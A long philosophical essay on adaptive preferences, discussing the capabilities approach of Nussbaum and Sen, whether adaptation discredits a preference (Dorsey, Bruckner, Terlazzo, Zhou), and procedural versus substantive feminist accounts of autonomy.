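The women learned different things. Vasanti had hated the abuse all along, but she came to believe that she was entitled to better and gained the means to leave. The villagers learned facts about food and hygiene. Jayamma comes closest to having adapted her preferences, but even she may have wanted equal pay and thought it a waste of effort to dwell on it. The philosopher H. E. Baber reads such cases as sensible bargains by women whose preferences had not changed.

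Nussbaum thinks policy should not give these women's earlier acceptance as much weight as their later demands. Under what she calls subjective welfarism, Jayamma's silence would be a reason to leave her wages alone. Nussbaum also rejects the usual revision of this view, which counts only the preferences people would have under ideal conditions. For example, the economist John Harsanyi wanted utilitarians to use the preferences a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible, and to exclude hostile preferences, such as those based on sadism or envy.

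Better information would have helped the villagers, but Vasanti already knew how her husband behaved. To get the right result in her case, a theorist would have to imagine her free from fear and hierarchy, and aware that she was her husband's equal. Those conditions rest on a moral view about how people should treat each other. Nussbaum thinks that theorists who use them are no longer relying on preferences, and should state and defend the moral view openly.

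### Ten capabilities, or none fixed in advance

Nussbaum's version of the capabilities approach lists ten central capabilities. She argues that governments should secure each of them for every citizen, up to a threshold.

| Capability | Real opportunities it includes |
|---|---|
| Life | Living to the end of a life of normal length |
| Bodily health | Good health, adequate food and shelter |
| Bodily integrity | Moving about freely, safety from assault (including at home), choice about sex and having children |
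| Senses, imagination and thought | An adequate education, free expression, religious freedom |
| Emotions | Loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without overwhelming fear |
| Practical reason | Forming a view of the good and planning one's life |
| Affiliation | Living with others, and being treated as an equal |
| Other species | Living with concern for animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laughing, playing and enjoying recreation |
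| Control over one's environment | Taking part in politics, owning property, seeking work on equal terms |

Nussbaum's list of capabilities corrects for adaptive preferences because it sets what a person is owed regardless of what she wants. Vasanti was owed safety at home even though she had resigned herself to her situation, and Jayamma is owed work on equal terms even though she does not complain. Nussbaum acknowledges that this goes against preferences many women have held about their own lives, as well as those of powerful men.

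Nussbaum gives desire some weight. People who have experienced the capabilities on her list generally do not want to go back, and she counts this in the list's favour. Her argument resembles Elster's test of imagining the farm labourer back on the farm. Both can mislead, because people get used to comforts as well as learning their value. The argument is also more convincing for some capabilities than others. Few people who can read would choose to be illiterate, but a person might learn a great deal about politics and then gladly withdraw from it.

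Sen has never adopted such a list. He objects to theorists fixing one list for all purposes before any public discussion, but not to listing capabilities for a particular purpose, such as a study of poverty. He thinks a society should decide which capabilities matter, and how much, through public reasoning, in which people give reasons and hear those of others. Sen had already observed in 1987 that capabilities are diverse, so somebody has to weigh them against each other, and that social change often consists of making people face those questions.

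Sen's version is more open to other people's values, but adaptation may distort the discussion. In the LibreTexts chapter, Robeyns warns that a group raised to have low ambitions may leave a capability off its list because it wrongly believes the capability is out of reach. If Jayamma and her colleagues had drawn up a list, equal pay might not have been on it. Sen could reply that discussion changes what people think, as politics and paid work do. That is plausible if Jayamma can hear from women who have won equal pay elsewhere, but less so if everyone in the room has worked at the same kiln. Nussbaum's list would protect Jayamma even in the second case, but only if Nussbaum is right about what belongs on it.

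### Opportunities and their use

Both authors answer the charge of paternalism mainly by arguing that governments should secure capabilities and leave people to decide whether to use them. Nussbaum claims that this avoids the problem only "to some extent".

Adult literacy classes are a good example for defenders of the capabilities approach. In a district where few women ask for lessons, an official who went by their present wants would fund none, while one who followed Nussbaum's list would open a class, and any woman who did not want to read could stay at home. The second official discounts the women's lack of interest when deciding what to provide, but does not override anybody.

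Even so, a class costs money. If the women would rather have a well, an official who opens a class puts her own ranking above theirs. Nussbaum holds that they are owed both, and that extra water does not make up for a lack of education. But an official who can afford only one still has to choose, and the women's own priorities seem a better guide than Nussbaum's list, which does not rank its items.

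The defence also requires that people who turn down an opportunity really had it. A woman whose husband would beat her for attending the class does not have the capability to attend, even though the class is open. Robeyns, in the LibreTexts chapter, describes a less obvious problem, in which a woman could attend but believes she cannot or should not. An official who assumes she has not adapted will mistake her absence for a free choice and respect it.

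Robeyns reports an analysis by the social policy researcher Tania Burchardt of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in one week of that year. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education, past deprivation and experience of inequality strongly influenced who did so. Burchardt regarded such a systematic pattern as an injustice, and Robeyns agrees. This does not mean that any particular school-leaver chose badly. One may have wanted to start work, and another may have come from a family that needed the wage, so that staying on was less of a real opportunity than it seemed.

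An official who accepts Burchardt's conclusion could offer grants, or send former pupils to talk to those thinking of leaving. She could also make staying on compulsory, as England has since done by requiring young people to remain in education or training until they are 18. Compulsory schooling secures a functioning, so the defence from opportunity does not cover it. Nussbaum accepts compulsion for children, because an adult who never went to school will lack many of the capabilities on the list, and Mill's presumption does not protect children. These points strongly support making a seven-year-old learn to read, but give weaker support for keeping a seventeen-year-old in class who understands the alternative. They provide no reason to compel Jayamma to attend a literacy class.

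Bans are harder to defend in this way because they remove options, but much depends on whose options they remove. A law against domestic violence restricts Vasanti's husband and gives her more opportunities. A law requiring equal pay restricts the kiln owner, but Jayamma could lose her job if he responded by hiring only men. A ban on wearing the veil restricts the woman herself. A supporter might argue that such a ban protects other people, such as daughters who could not otherwise refuse the custom. A supporter could also argue that some choices would destroy the person's later freedom, which was Mill's reason for refusing to enforce a contract of slavery. If neither argument applies, the supporter is overriding an adult's preference for her own good, and the fact that the preference may be adaptive does not justify doing so.

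Nussbaum values choice as a critical use of reason, though she admits that many people do not live this way. An official who made such reasoning a condition of choice could dismiss any unreflective refusal as no choice at all. Leaving people to decide whether to use an opportunity would then protect only those who reflect in the way the official approves of. The defence is much stronger if a woman may turn down a class without having to give good reasons.

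### Robeyns's caution

Adaptation is a popular reason for preferring capabilities to happiness, and Robeyns thinks it is real, based on Burchardt's findings and cases described by Khader. But in the LibreTexts chapter she also cites David Clark, who concluded in 2009 that the evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support and is hard to interpret. She adds Khader's warnings that outsiders may mistake practical obstacles for psychological ones, misread a trade-off between two goods, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. Large surveys can show whether aspirations differ systematically by class, caste or gender, but Robeyns notes that when they do, researchers cannot always remove the effects of unjust adaptation from the data.

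If adaptation turned out to be rare, part of Sen's argument would survive, because malnutrition would still harm people, including cheerful ones. His claim that happiness and desire mislead policymakers in practice would be weaker. It would also not hold for everyone, since an official who asked Kalpana, the Calcutta pavement dweller, what she wanted would have learned what she lacked without consulting a list of capabilities.

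## Does adaptation itself discredit a preference?

Sen and Nussbaum can conclude that a contented person is badly off without finding any fault in her preferences. The outsider's argument depends on such a fault, because its second premise is that preferences shaped by constraint are poor guides to a person's interests or are not her own. But other people and circumstances have shaped almost everything anybody wants. The philosopher Ann Levey dislikes high heels and make-up because her brothers ridiculed her when she first tried them as a girl. She loves meatloaf because she grew up eating her mother's, which was excellent, and nobody would tell her to distrust that preference.

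Levey counts both as adaptive preferences, since she applies the term to any preference that responds to past choices and available options. On the narrower definition, in which the alternatives must have been unavailable or seemed so, neither clearly qualifies. If meatloaf had been the only meat dish her family could afford, her liking for it would be adaptive, but it is hard to see why it would be less trustworthy. Other influences can also be more dubious than a lack of options. Her brothers' ridicule seems a worse reason for disliking high heels than growing up in a town where no shop sold them. Upbringing also shapes preferences partly by limiting options, since a child raised in one religion rarely gets a serious chance to try the others. Anyone who discounts adaptive preferences but not inherited tastes and faiths has to explain the difference.

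### Dorsey's two tests

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that adaptation is a red herring. If a preference such as the contentment of Tagore's wife is a problem, he claims, it is a problem for some reason other than being adaptive. He takes no position on whether the familiar cases are harmless. If he is right, philosophers who have revised their theories of wellbeing, morality or justice to deal with adaptive preferences have been trying to solve the wrong problem.

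Dorsey uses two tests to assess accounts of what is wrong with adaptive preferences. An account passes the explanatory test if it identifies something that would make the troubling cases troubling. It fails the red herring test if adaptation plays no part in the explanation, because the same defect could be just as bad in a preference with a different history. Many accounts pass one test, but passing both is difficult.

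An appeal to objective harm can pass the explanatory test. The wife's contentment with unsanitary rooms is worrying because such rooms damage health. But a rich eccentric who chose the same rooms would be just as likely to fall ill. The rooms cause the harm however the person came to accept them, so this account fails the red herring test.

Many adaptive preferences are also harmless. Dorsey's example is a trumpet player who takes up the trombone. Suppose that her school band had no room for another trumpet, and that after a year she prefers the trombone and would not go back. Constraint explains her preference, but nobody has reason to doubt it. The preference would be no more suspect if she became a professional trombonist and it mattered a great deal to her, so the example does not depend on the choice of instrument being trivial.

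The usual alternative is to say that adaptation makes a preference less autonomous. If this loss of autonomy is serious, we should worry about the trombonist's preference as well as the wife's, and if it is minor, it does not explain why the wife's case is so much worse. A defender could reply that only some kinds of adaptation undermine autonomy, such as those that work through fear or low self-esteem. But fear can also distort the preferences of somebody with plenty of options, so the defender would now be objecting to fear rather than to adaptation. Theorists of autonomy disagree about which influences undermine it.

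Other candidates have similar problems. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some adaptive preferences involve faulty reasoning, because people change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. For example, a woman rejected by a law firm might say that it is not a "serious" firm. She used to mean by "serious" that a firm did interesting work, but now she means little more than that it would hire her. This would be a mistake, but people could also make it out of loyalty or vanity, and the trombonist need not have made it.

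Enoch, in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, suggests that the flaw in adaptive preferences is that people typically form them for the wrong kind of reason. The pain of wanting grapes one cannot reach is a reason to get rid of the desire, but it has no bearing on how good the grapes are. This flaw comes closer to passing the red herring test, because the lack of options creates the wrong kind of reason. However, Enoch doubts that the flaw matters morally or politically, and the trombonist may have it too. Colburn's proposal, covert influence, applies equally to advertising, which may work on people with a full range of options. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed in that way.

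Dorsey's argument is strong against the claim that adaptation is a defect in itself, but weaker against the claim that it is a warning sign. Adaptation can be a reason to look for a problem without being one, just as the smell of gas in a kitchen is a reason to look for a leak even though the smell itself does no harm.

### Keeping a preference one did not choose

One can ask whether a person would keep a preference instead of how it began. Donald Bruckner proposed this two years before his reply to Colburn, and Breakey relies on his test, which counts an adaptive preference as rational if the person would endorse it upon reflection, even if she has never actually examined it. Bruckner argues against Elster that a person can autonomously keep a preference that she did not autonomously acquire.

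The trombonist easily passes the test. She can admit that she changed instruments because the band was full and add that she has come to love the low parts. Aesop's fox fails, because when he asks himself why he thinks the grapes are sour, he will find no evidence. The test therefore uses each person's own judgment to separate the two cases, without relying on an outsider's view of what is worth wanting.

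Breakey uses the test to defend a large class of adaptations, which he calls Hellenistic after the Stoics and Epicureans. In these cases, a person finds that a desire is unlikely to be satisfied and makes her unhappy, so she comes to lose it. Hopeless desires lead to disappointment, cause anxiety about things that other people control, can be unpleasant to feel, and take time and effort from other aims. Since nearly everyone wants to be happy, Breakey expects most people to endorse losing such desires. He thinks this holds even when the change was largely unconscious, whereas Elster would require deliberate planning.

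Breakey makes an exception for adaptations that rest on a mistake. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus observed that men flattered girls from the age of 14, and that the girls concluded they were good only for giving men pleasure and put their hopes in adorning themselves. Breakey thinks these girls adapted without knowing about other ways of being happy, or how unreliable this one was. If they were better informed, they would probably not endorse the result.

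This exception shows the main difficulty with the test, which is deciding how much the imagined reflection should include. If it includes only what the person already believes, a woman who has learned to think little of herself may endorse a life of neglect, because she judges it by the standards the neglect taught her. If it includes full knowledge of every alternative, no real person could carry it out, and an outsider would have to guess what she would conclude. Reflection can also leave errors in place, since someone might think hard and still insist on circular preferences, such as tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea.

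An aid worker can still use a modest version. She can tell a woman about one or two alternatives the woman has not considered and ask whether she still wants what she wanted before. If she does, this is some evidence that her preference does not depend on ignorance of those alternatives. It is much weaker evidence that satisfying the preference is good for her, since rational, reflective people can still be wrong about their interests.

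### The lawyer who became a stonemason

Bruckner's test concerns a preference as it is now, but a person can also regret how she came to have it. In 2018 Rosa Terlazzo argued that an adaptive preference can be bad for a person to acquire but good for her to satisfy once she has it. Her example is a would-be lawyer who becomes a stonemason. Terlazzo is interested in transformative experiences, which change what a person cares about, and a working life in a trade can be one.

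Suppose that at 18 the woman wanted to study law but could not afford to. To use invented figures, her life would have been worth 9 to her as a lawyer and is worth 7 as a stonemason, so being shut out of law made it worse by 2. By 40 she is skilled at her work, most of her friends are masons, and she finds contracts dull, so moving into law now would give her a life worth 5. An outsider who steered her into a law firm to correct her adaptive love of stone would make her life worse by another 2.

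Terlazzo argues that both halves of her claim hold on all the most widely defended accounts of wellbeing. The woman's case illustrates how this could be so. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, she now wants to work with stone. If it is enjoyment, she enjoys the work. If some things, such as achievement and friendship, are good for people whatever they think of them, she now has more of both in the stoneyard than she would have as a trainee solicitor. Yet each account could have favoured the law when she was 18.

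This also helps the ordinal utilitarian, who could not choose between the fox's rankings from before and after the fence. On Terlazzo's view, one does not always have to choose, because the two rankings can answer different questions. The earlier ranking bears on whether it was good for the person to be put in a position where she would adapt, and the later one bears on what would benefit her now.

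Somebody who meets the stonemason at 40 can therefore accept that she lost something without concluding that her present wants are a poor guide to her interests. If he wants to help, better tools or a pension would probably do more for her than a place at law school. He could also offer the place, provided she can refuse it without losing anything else. Her past is more useful in deciding how to help an 18-year-old who is about to give up law for the same reason, because a grant would reach the younger woman in time.

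The argument does not excuse those who limited her options. A local firm that refused to train women could not defend itself by pointing out that she now likes her work, because she suffered a real loss at 18. She might also be owed compensation, even if she does not ask for it.

Adaptation can make something good for a person only up to a point. A stonemason can come to love stone, but no change in her preferences will protect her lungs from the dust. Terlazzo claims only that the objects of adaptive preferences *can* become better for people than the alternatives. Someone who arrives later has to find out whether this has happened, and the woman's low opinion of legal work may not be much evidence if she has never done any. They would both learn more if she spent a few weeks in a law office, the kind of trial that Elster proposed.

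### Poachers and poisonous berries

Critics of adaptive preferences could accept all this and say that cases like the trombonists' were never their concern. Zhou (2025), in *Ectogenesis, gestational preferences and the social coercion argument*, reserves the term "adaptive preference" for preferences that a person forms in response to injustice and that harm her. A woman who takes up healthy eating and exercise in reaction to a misogynistic ideal of thinness has a preference that injustice helped to shape, but it does her good. A preference for risky sports may harm the person who has it, but injustice did not produce it. Zhou thinks neither preference is normally a moral concern.

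In Zhou's example, poachers drive another fox away from the grapes into an area where only poisonous berries grow. To survive, she decides to like the berries and dislike grapes, and after a long effort she becomes addicted to the berries. Zhou argues that Elster and Bovens would have to call her preference rational, because she formed it deliberately and it fits with her other preferences. This is a little unfair to Elster, who lists addiction as one way that non-autonomous wants can form. But even without the addiction, the story shows that a deliberate and consistent change of preference can leave someone in a bad position.

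It is less clear that the fox's *preference* harms her. While she can get only berries, she will eat them whether she likes them or not, and liking them makes her meals more pleasant. The poachers harmed her by cutting her off from the grapes. Her preference begins to harm her when the poachers leave and she keeps eating berries although she could have grapes. The same preference can be harmless or useful when a person has few options and become harmful when she gets more. An official who opens a new school or clinic therefore has good reason to check whether old preferences are keeping people away, although they may also be staying away for other reasons.

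Zhou keeps two conditions from Khader's definition of adaptive preferences but drops a third, that the person could plausibly change the preference for one more consistent with her flourishing and would endorse the change. Zhou drops it because the outcome of an intervention may not settle whether a preference was adaptive. If a person still prefers manual labour after AI replaces her job, she may really enjoy the work, or losing the job may have been the wrong remedy for an unjust situation that called for dignified work. This is a fair point about evidence, but without the third condition, a person's continued endorsement of her preference no longer counts against calling it adaptive, whereas under Bruckner's test it could be decisive.

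### Pregnancy or an artificial womb

Zhou applies this definition to women who say they would rather be pregnant than use ectogenesis, the development of a baby entirely outside the body from conception to birth. Nobody can yet do this for humans. In the closest research Zhou cites, from 2017, a team in Philadelphia kept extremely premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in a "biobag". Zhou imagines a future in which the technology is safe, and asks how much weight present attitudes should have in deciding whether to pursue it.

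The case for harm is that pregnancy is dangerous. Zhou cites World Health Organization figures showing that a woman died of maternal causes almost every two minutes in 2020, and other research suggesting that more than a third of women have lasting health problems after giving birth. A woman might still accept these risks for something she values more. Some women value the bodily closeness of pregnancy or see it as a meaningful challenge. Zhou does not count these preferences as adaptive, since women might have them in a fully equal society.

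Zhou does count preferences for pregnancy as adaptive when they arise because a society ties women's worth to childbearing. Studies of infertile women in Nigeria found that they often faced abusive marriages, divorce, abandonment and mistreatment in old age. Zhou argues that where women have few other routes to recognition, many come to see pregnancy as central to who they are, and learn to see its pain as part of being a good mother. But some of these women may choose pregnancy only to avoid divorce. Their preferences have not adapted if they would choose an artificial womb as soon as it was safe for them to do so.

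This is a contestable use of the idea. Artificial wombs do not exist yet and nobody knows how risky they would be, so a woman who says today that she would not trust one may be making a sensible judgment. Zhou cites a small survey in which some women worried that artificial wombs could harm babies, and accepts that similar fears might persist in an equal society. The opposite preference would also be open to social influence. Zhou argues that a woman who chose ectogenesis under social pressure to put her baby's health first could still be choosing autonomously, by the same liberal standard that respects the choices of women who undergo risky womb transplants because their society values pregnancy.

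Zhou's two conditions also do not fit together well. Imagine two women who face the same medical risks and would gain equally from pregnancy, one because she loves the experience and the other because her community will respect her for it. If the gains outweigh the risks for the first woman, they should for the second too. Yet Zhou would count only the second woman's preference as adaptive, arguing from Sen that the benefits of complying with an oppressive system do not make up for the deprivation it imposes. This is a reasonable complaint about the system but a less convincing account of the second woman's choice, because refusing pregnancy would lose her the respect without ending the oppression. Zhou discounts her gains because of where they come from, so injustice is already part of the judgment that her preference harms her.

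### Whether this concedes Dorsey's point

On Zhou's account, the poachers' fox is badly off because the berries are poisonous and because the poachers wronged her. Both would also be true of a second fox in the same place who hated the berries and still wanted grapes. Adaptation affects neither fact, so Zhou has largely conceded Dorsey's point, although the restricted definition is still useful for picking out cases that deserve attention.

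Enoch's positive proposal has a similar consequence. He holds that a preference is nonautonomous if an injustice played an appropriate role in its causal history. Injustice thus replaces the lack of options in Elster's account, so a fox cut off from the grapes by a landslide might be autonomous while one cut off by poachers is not, even if they felt the same about berries. The diagnosis also becomes more dangerous to the person who receives it because, as Pettigrew (2024) explains Enoch's view in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, actions based on such preferences lack the usual protection against interference. Zhou opposes paternalistic interference in these choices. She holds that women have a right to be pregnant whether or not their preference is adaptive, and that the proper response is to remove the injustice and widen access to the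 alternatives. If injustice is what makes a preference suspect, it seems odd to respond by taking away some of the victim's freedom.

Adaptation does make one difference between the two foxes, in that only the second complains. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the homes in a district are damp enough to make people ill. Among women who have not adapted, 90% of those in healthy homes and 30% of those in damp ones tell a visiting official that their home is fine, so when one of them says this, there is a 75% chance that her home is healthy. Among women who have adapted, the figures are 90% and 80%, so the chance is only about 53%, barely better than the 50% the official started with.

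This is a good reason to give the adapted women's answers less weight, and it supports a narrow version of premise 2. But it would apply equally to women who were too polite or too frightened to complain, so Dorsey could fairly say that what matters is how little the answers depend on the state of the women's homes, whatever the cause. The argument also requires a fact, such as damp, that the official can check independently of what the women want. There may be no such fact when he asks the stonemason whether she likes her work, because her liking it is a large part of what makes the work good for her.

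## Procedural and substantive autonomy, and norms absorbed from oppression

A person's answers can be poor evidence of her interests even when her wants are plainly her own. The other half of premise 2 in the outsider's argument is that a preference shaped by constraint may not be her own. If the outsider could show this, he would have a stronger case for setting the preference aside, because he could say he was siding with her against one that other people had instilled in her.

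Philosophers discuss this claim in terms of autonomy, which means acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. Many test their theories on Thomas Hill's invented case of a deferential wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and makes love whenever he is in the mood. She moves to a new city for his career and considers her own friendships insignificant by comparison. He does not defer to her in return. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his.

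Nobody threatens the wife, and she does not doubt her role. If she learned that role from a society that expects women to serve, she is an example of internalized oppression, in which members of a subordinated group accept the norms that subordinate them. She is one of the "hard cases" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* because feminists disagree about whether she is autonomous.

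### Endorsement and history

Harry Frankfurt's account begins with second-order desires. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes she didn't is moved by a desire that is not fully hers, while one who is glad to be a smoker acts autonomously. In Frankfurt's later terms, a preference is a person's own if she wholeheartedly identifies with it. Gerald Dworkin also began from a person's reflection on her desires, but added conditions on how the reflection came about, because a person could pass Frankfurt's test even if a hypnotist had implanted both her craving and her wholehearted approval of it.

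These are procedural accounts, on which a preference is a person's own if she formed or endorsed it in the right way, whatever its content. A nun, a full-time mother and a company director can all be autonomous, and an outsider cannot disqualify their preferences just because he does not share them. The deferential wife can be autonomous too, because she wants to defer and is glad that she wants to, so she passes Frankfurt's test.

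Marilyn Friedman argues, using the example of another housewife, that the test can also pick out the wrong desire. This woman dislikes washing the dishes, but she grew up believing that a good wife does such work gladly, so she wishes she didn't mind. By Frankfurt's test, the wish is hers and the dislike is foreign to her, like the unwilling smoker's craving. Friedman thinks the dislike could just as well be the one reaction that her upbringing failed to train out of her, and the wish a product of that training.

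John Christman's test can reach Friedman's answer, because it allows the woman to question the wish as well as the dislike. In his first version, a preference is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to the process. In the later version, a preference is hers unless, if she reflected critically on how she came by it, she would feel alienated from it, by judging it badly or reacting against it. Colburn would also have her look at the preference's history, but only to find out whether the preference depends on her not knowing that history.

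Suppose the woman remembers her mother praising her for singing at the sink while her brothers went out to play. If the memory makes her angry with her wish to enjoy housework, the wish is not hers, but if it makes her proud, it is. Christman's test therefore handles her case better than Frankfurt's does, though an outsider could not predict the result without knowing her well.

The deferential wife is a harder case. She may be grateful to those who taught her to defer, just as the woman whose neglect taught her to think little of herself endorses that neglect. Paul Benson raised this objection with the example of a successful 18-year-old student who spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure because she feels bad about not having "the right look". He argues that the norm is so deeply ingrained that she would not have resisted it even if she had noticed herself absorbing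 it.

Diana Meyers offers a procedural account that can question the autonomy of Hill's deferential wife without criticising what she wants. Meyers defines autonomy by skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction, which upbringing can stunt. The wife hardly forms interests of her own, which suggests that her skill of self-definition is weak. Meyers thinks education can strengthen such skills, and describes programmes about female genital cutting that asked women to explore their own feelings and to imagine the lives of women with the same religion in other cultures. But a wife who had all three skills and still chose to put her husband first would count as autonomous. Meyers accepts this because she thinks an autonomous life need not be a good one.

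### What a person wants, and how she sees herself

In "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000), Natalie Stoljar argued that no such procedure is enough for autonomy. She drew on the sociologist Kristin Luker's 1970s interviews with women seeking abortions who had risked pregnancy although they knew about contraception. Luker concluded that the women had weighed costs and benefits as they saw them, and had not merely been careless. Using contraception meant admitting that they planned to have sex, and they had learned that respectable women did not. A pregnancy might prove their worth as women, or lead a man to marry them.

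Stoljar argued that women who reason like this can satisfy the procedural accounts. She traced many feminists' intuition that something is still wrong with the women's autonomy to the norms the women relied on. If a woman accepts that planning for sex is shameful, or that childbearing is what makes her valuable, her preference is not autonomous in Stoljar's view, however carefully she reached it. This is a substantive account, which holds that some contents or social conditions stop a preference from being the person's own.

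Stoljar's argument therefore depends largely on whether the women believed the norms. It does not apply to a woman who sees nothing shameful in planning for sex but knows that her boyfriend will despise her for it, because she is only predicting his reaction. An interview in which a woman mentions the shame may not show whether she believes the norm herself. The argument also has to avoid treating every mistaken value as foreign to the person who holds it, since people can hold false and harmful views that are fully their own.

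Anita Superson's claim is easy to confuse with Stoljar's. In "Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests" (2005), she argued that full-information tests like Harsanyi's fail to exclude the slavish desires that oppression can produce in women. She added a condition, inspired by Kant, that excludes desires a person would find irrational to adopt if she appreciated her own equal worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites her alongside Hill, who thinks that the deferential wife makes a moral mistake by failing to respect herself. But as Enoch points out, Superson insists that her constraints are constraints of rationality, not morality. If she is right, an outsider has a reason to think the wife's desire is defective, but he needs a further argument to show that it is not hers, because people have many irrational desires of their own.

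On other accounts, autonomy depends on a person's attitude to herself, not on the content of her preferences. Benson describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as an illness. She trusts him and the medical establishment, and comes to regard herself as incompetent. Her reasoning is intact, but Benson holds that she has lost the sense of self-worth that autonomy requires, since she no longer sees herself as fit to answer for her own conduct. The deferential wife may also lack autonomy by this standard, but the student who worries about her looks may not, because she can be quite confident in defending her beauty treatments by the standards of the fashion industry.

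Andrea Westlund requires that a person be disposed to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, only one of whom will engage with critics. That woman is autonomous even if the critics never convince her, and the other is not. The deferential wife would probably fail this test, because she would answer with her husband's reasons if asked why she defers. The test appeals to outsiders because they can begin to apply it by talking to the woman. A woman who refuses to answer them may still pass, though, since she may be ready to defend her way of life to her sister but see no reason to defend it to an aid worker.

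### Lives without control

Oppression can limit autonomy without changing what anybody wants. Veltman and Piper (2014), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, write that oppression can block the options a person needs to act on her values, and can stunt her concern for herself and her ability to criticise social norms. Feminists call a theory of autonomy "relational" if it takes account of how social relationships form and affect people. Most procedural accounts can be relational, since they allow that an upbringing may help or hinder reflection.

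Marina Oshana makes a stronger claim, that some social conditions are part of what autonomy is. A person must have actual power over the important matters in her life. Oshana says the deferential wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". She also describes a woman under the Taliban who approves of the regime but is not allowed to earn a living, travel without a male relative or have a say in her children's schooling. Her approval gives her no control over these things. Conversely, in Oshana's view, a competent prisoner who has just left jail is autonomous even if he would like to go back.

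This account gives little support to premise 2. Oshana assesses a whole life rather than a single preference, and a serf who has no control over his work may still have views about religion, marriage or music that are fully his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the difference between global and local autonomy. An outsider who learns that a woman lacks power over her life has learned that someone should give her more of it, but not which of her preferences to distrust.

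### Preferences that injustice has shaped

Enoch's account, by contrast, applies to particular preferences. His main example is a woman in a highly conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She approves of this preference without inner conflict. He thinks such a case refutes both Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts, because her complete approval seems to make her less autonomous. Frankfurt could reply that if nothing in her objects, there is no suppressed self to defend. Enoch sees the absence of any objection as oppression succeeding completely, and would accept this reply only if there were no alternative.

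Enoch does not think the content of her preference is the problem either. Another woman might go hungry for her husband's sake out of pure love, in a society where nobody expected it of her, and he sees no failure of autonomy there. And if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the good ones would not be her own. Enoch concludes that the moral character of a preference's history matters, which is why injustice has a role in his account.

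For Enoch's claim to apply, the injustice must normally be done to the person herself, and it must shape the preference in the right way, though he admits that he cannot say exactly what the right way is. For example, if a kidnapper locked a man in a room with a piano for years and the man came to love playing, that love would still be his own. Enoch also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so a preference is less autonomous the graver the injustice and the more it shaped the preference. Inner conflict, and perhaps false belief, can also make a preference less autonomous.

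A person can also make a preference her own later, perhaps by understanding how it arose and endorsing it. This sounds like Christman's test, but Enoch suggests that the motives behind the endorsement must themselves be free of the deficit. The deferential wife would find this condition hard to meet. If the same upbringing taught her both to defer and to admire deference, her approval cannot make the preference her own, and it is hard to say what would.

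Richard Pettigrew thinks that how a preference forms matters, as well as the injustice behind it (*Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2026). He imagines Holt, who never wanted children but has one under pressure from a partner and from a society that penalises childless people. Looking after the child leads Holt to see play, which once looked dull, as a way of forming a bond, and to value being a parent. If Holt later agrees to have another child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective, even though injustice led to the preference behind it.

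Pettigrew contrasts Holt with a woman who became extremely generous because her family punished her whenever she sought anything for herself. He thinks it is somewhat wrong for a visitor to accept an ornament she offers, even though she reflectively endorses her generosity. Both faced unjust pressure, but Holt's preference came from paying attention to the thing itself, which left room for Holt to make up their own mind, while the woman's came from the need to avoid punishment. Pettigrew describes a different failure in a person who risks death in surgery because everything around him has taught him that only productive lives have value. The patient had room to decide, but no access to other ways of thinking.

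This refinement helps an outsider by giving him more specific questions than whether a society is unjust. He can ask whether a woman has any real experience of what she now prefers, whether she would have been punished for preferring something else, and whether she has met anyone who thinks differently. The answers will often be mixed. The deferential wife has years of experience attending closely to her husband, but she may also have learned as a girl that selfish women end up alone.

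### The cost of each kind of account

Both procedural and substantive accounts have a serious drawback. On a procedural account, the more thoroughly a woman has absorbed a norm, the more likely it is to count as her own. A wife whose upbringing removed every doubt about deferring to her husband counts as clearly autonomous, while one with occasional doubts is a borderline case.

On a substantive account, oppressed people can lack autonomy simply because they are oppressed or because of the norms they accept. But autonomy is also the usual reason for not interfering with people's choices. If a woman's choice is not autonomous, an official who overrides it can deny that he is violating her autonomy. Oppressed people's carefully considered decisions are then less protected than powerful people's whims, even though oppressed people have the most reason to fear interference.

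Procedural accounts partly share this second problem. If autonomy requires reflective skills, and oppression tends to stunt them, oppressed people will more often fall short of autonomy. But an outsider would have to establish case by case that a particular person lacked the required skills.

### Khader's case against socially constituted autonomy

In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) argues that accounts that make good social conditions part of autonomy, as Oshana's does, badly serve two purposes for which feminists want the concept in an unjust world. The first is to describe a character worth having, that of a person who knows her own interests and stands up to oppression. The second is to set limits to paternalism. Khader judges the accounts by these purposes because feminists have conflicting intuitions about the hard cases.

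Khader begins with character. A list of opportunities that people ought to have does not tell anyone how to act. To guide action, the account would have to say that an autonomous person uses those opportunities, but an oppressed person lacks some of them. Her example is Lydia, an attorney and a woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes, maintains a certain body shape and asserts herself only indirectly, because colleagues and clients then see her as competent and not aggressive. Complying brings her better cases and promotions, but it does nothing to weaken the expectation that women like her should comply, and may strengthen it.

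If the account defines the relevant opportunities by what counts as success in Lydia's society, then to be autonomous she should pursue that success, and so do what the beauty norms demand. Khader finds it perverse to present this as an ideal of resistance. If the account instead defines them by what an equal society would offer, Lydia should act as though she already lived in one and bear the penalties. A woman who acted as though there were no penalty for reporting harassment could lose her job. Khader adds that an individual who ignores a norm is unlikely to change it, since that usually takes collective action, and that victims should not have to carry most of the burden of ending their own oppression.

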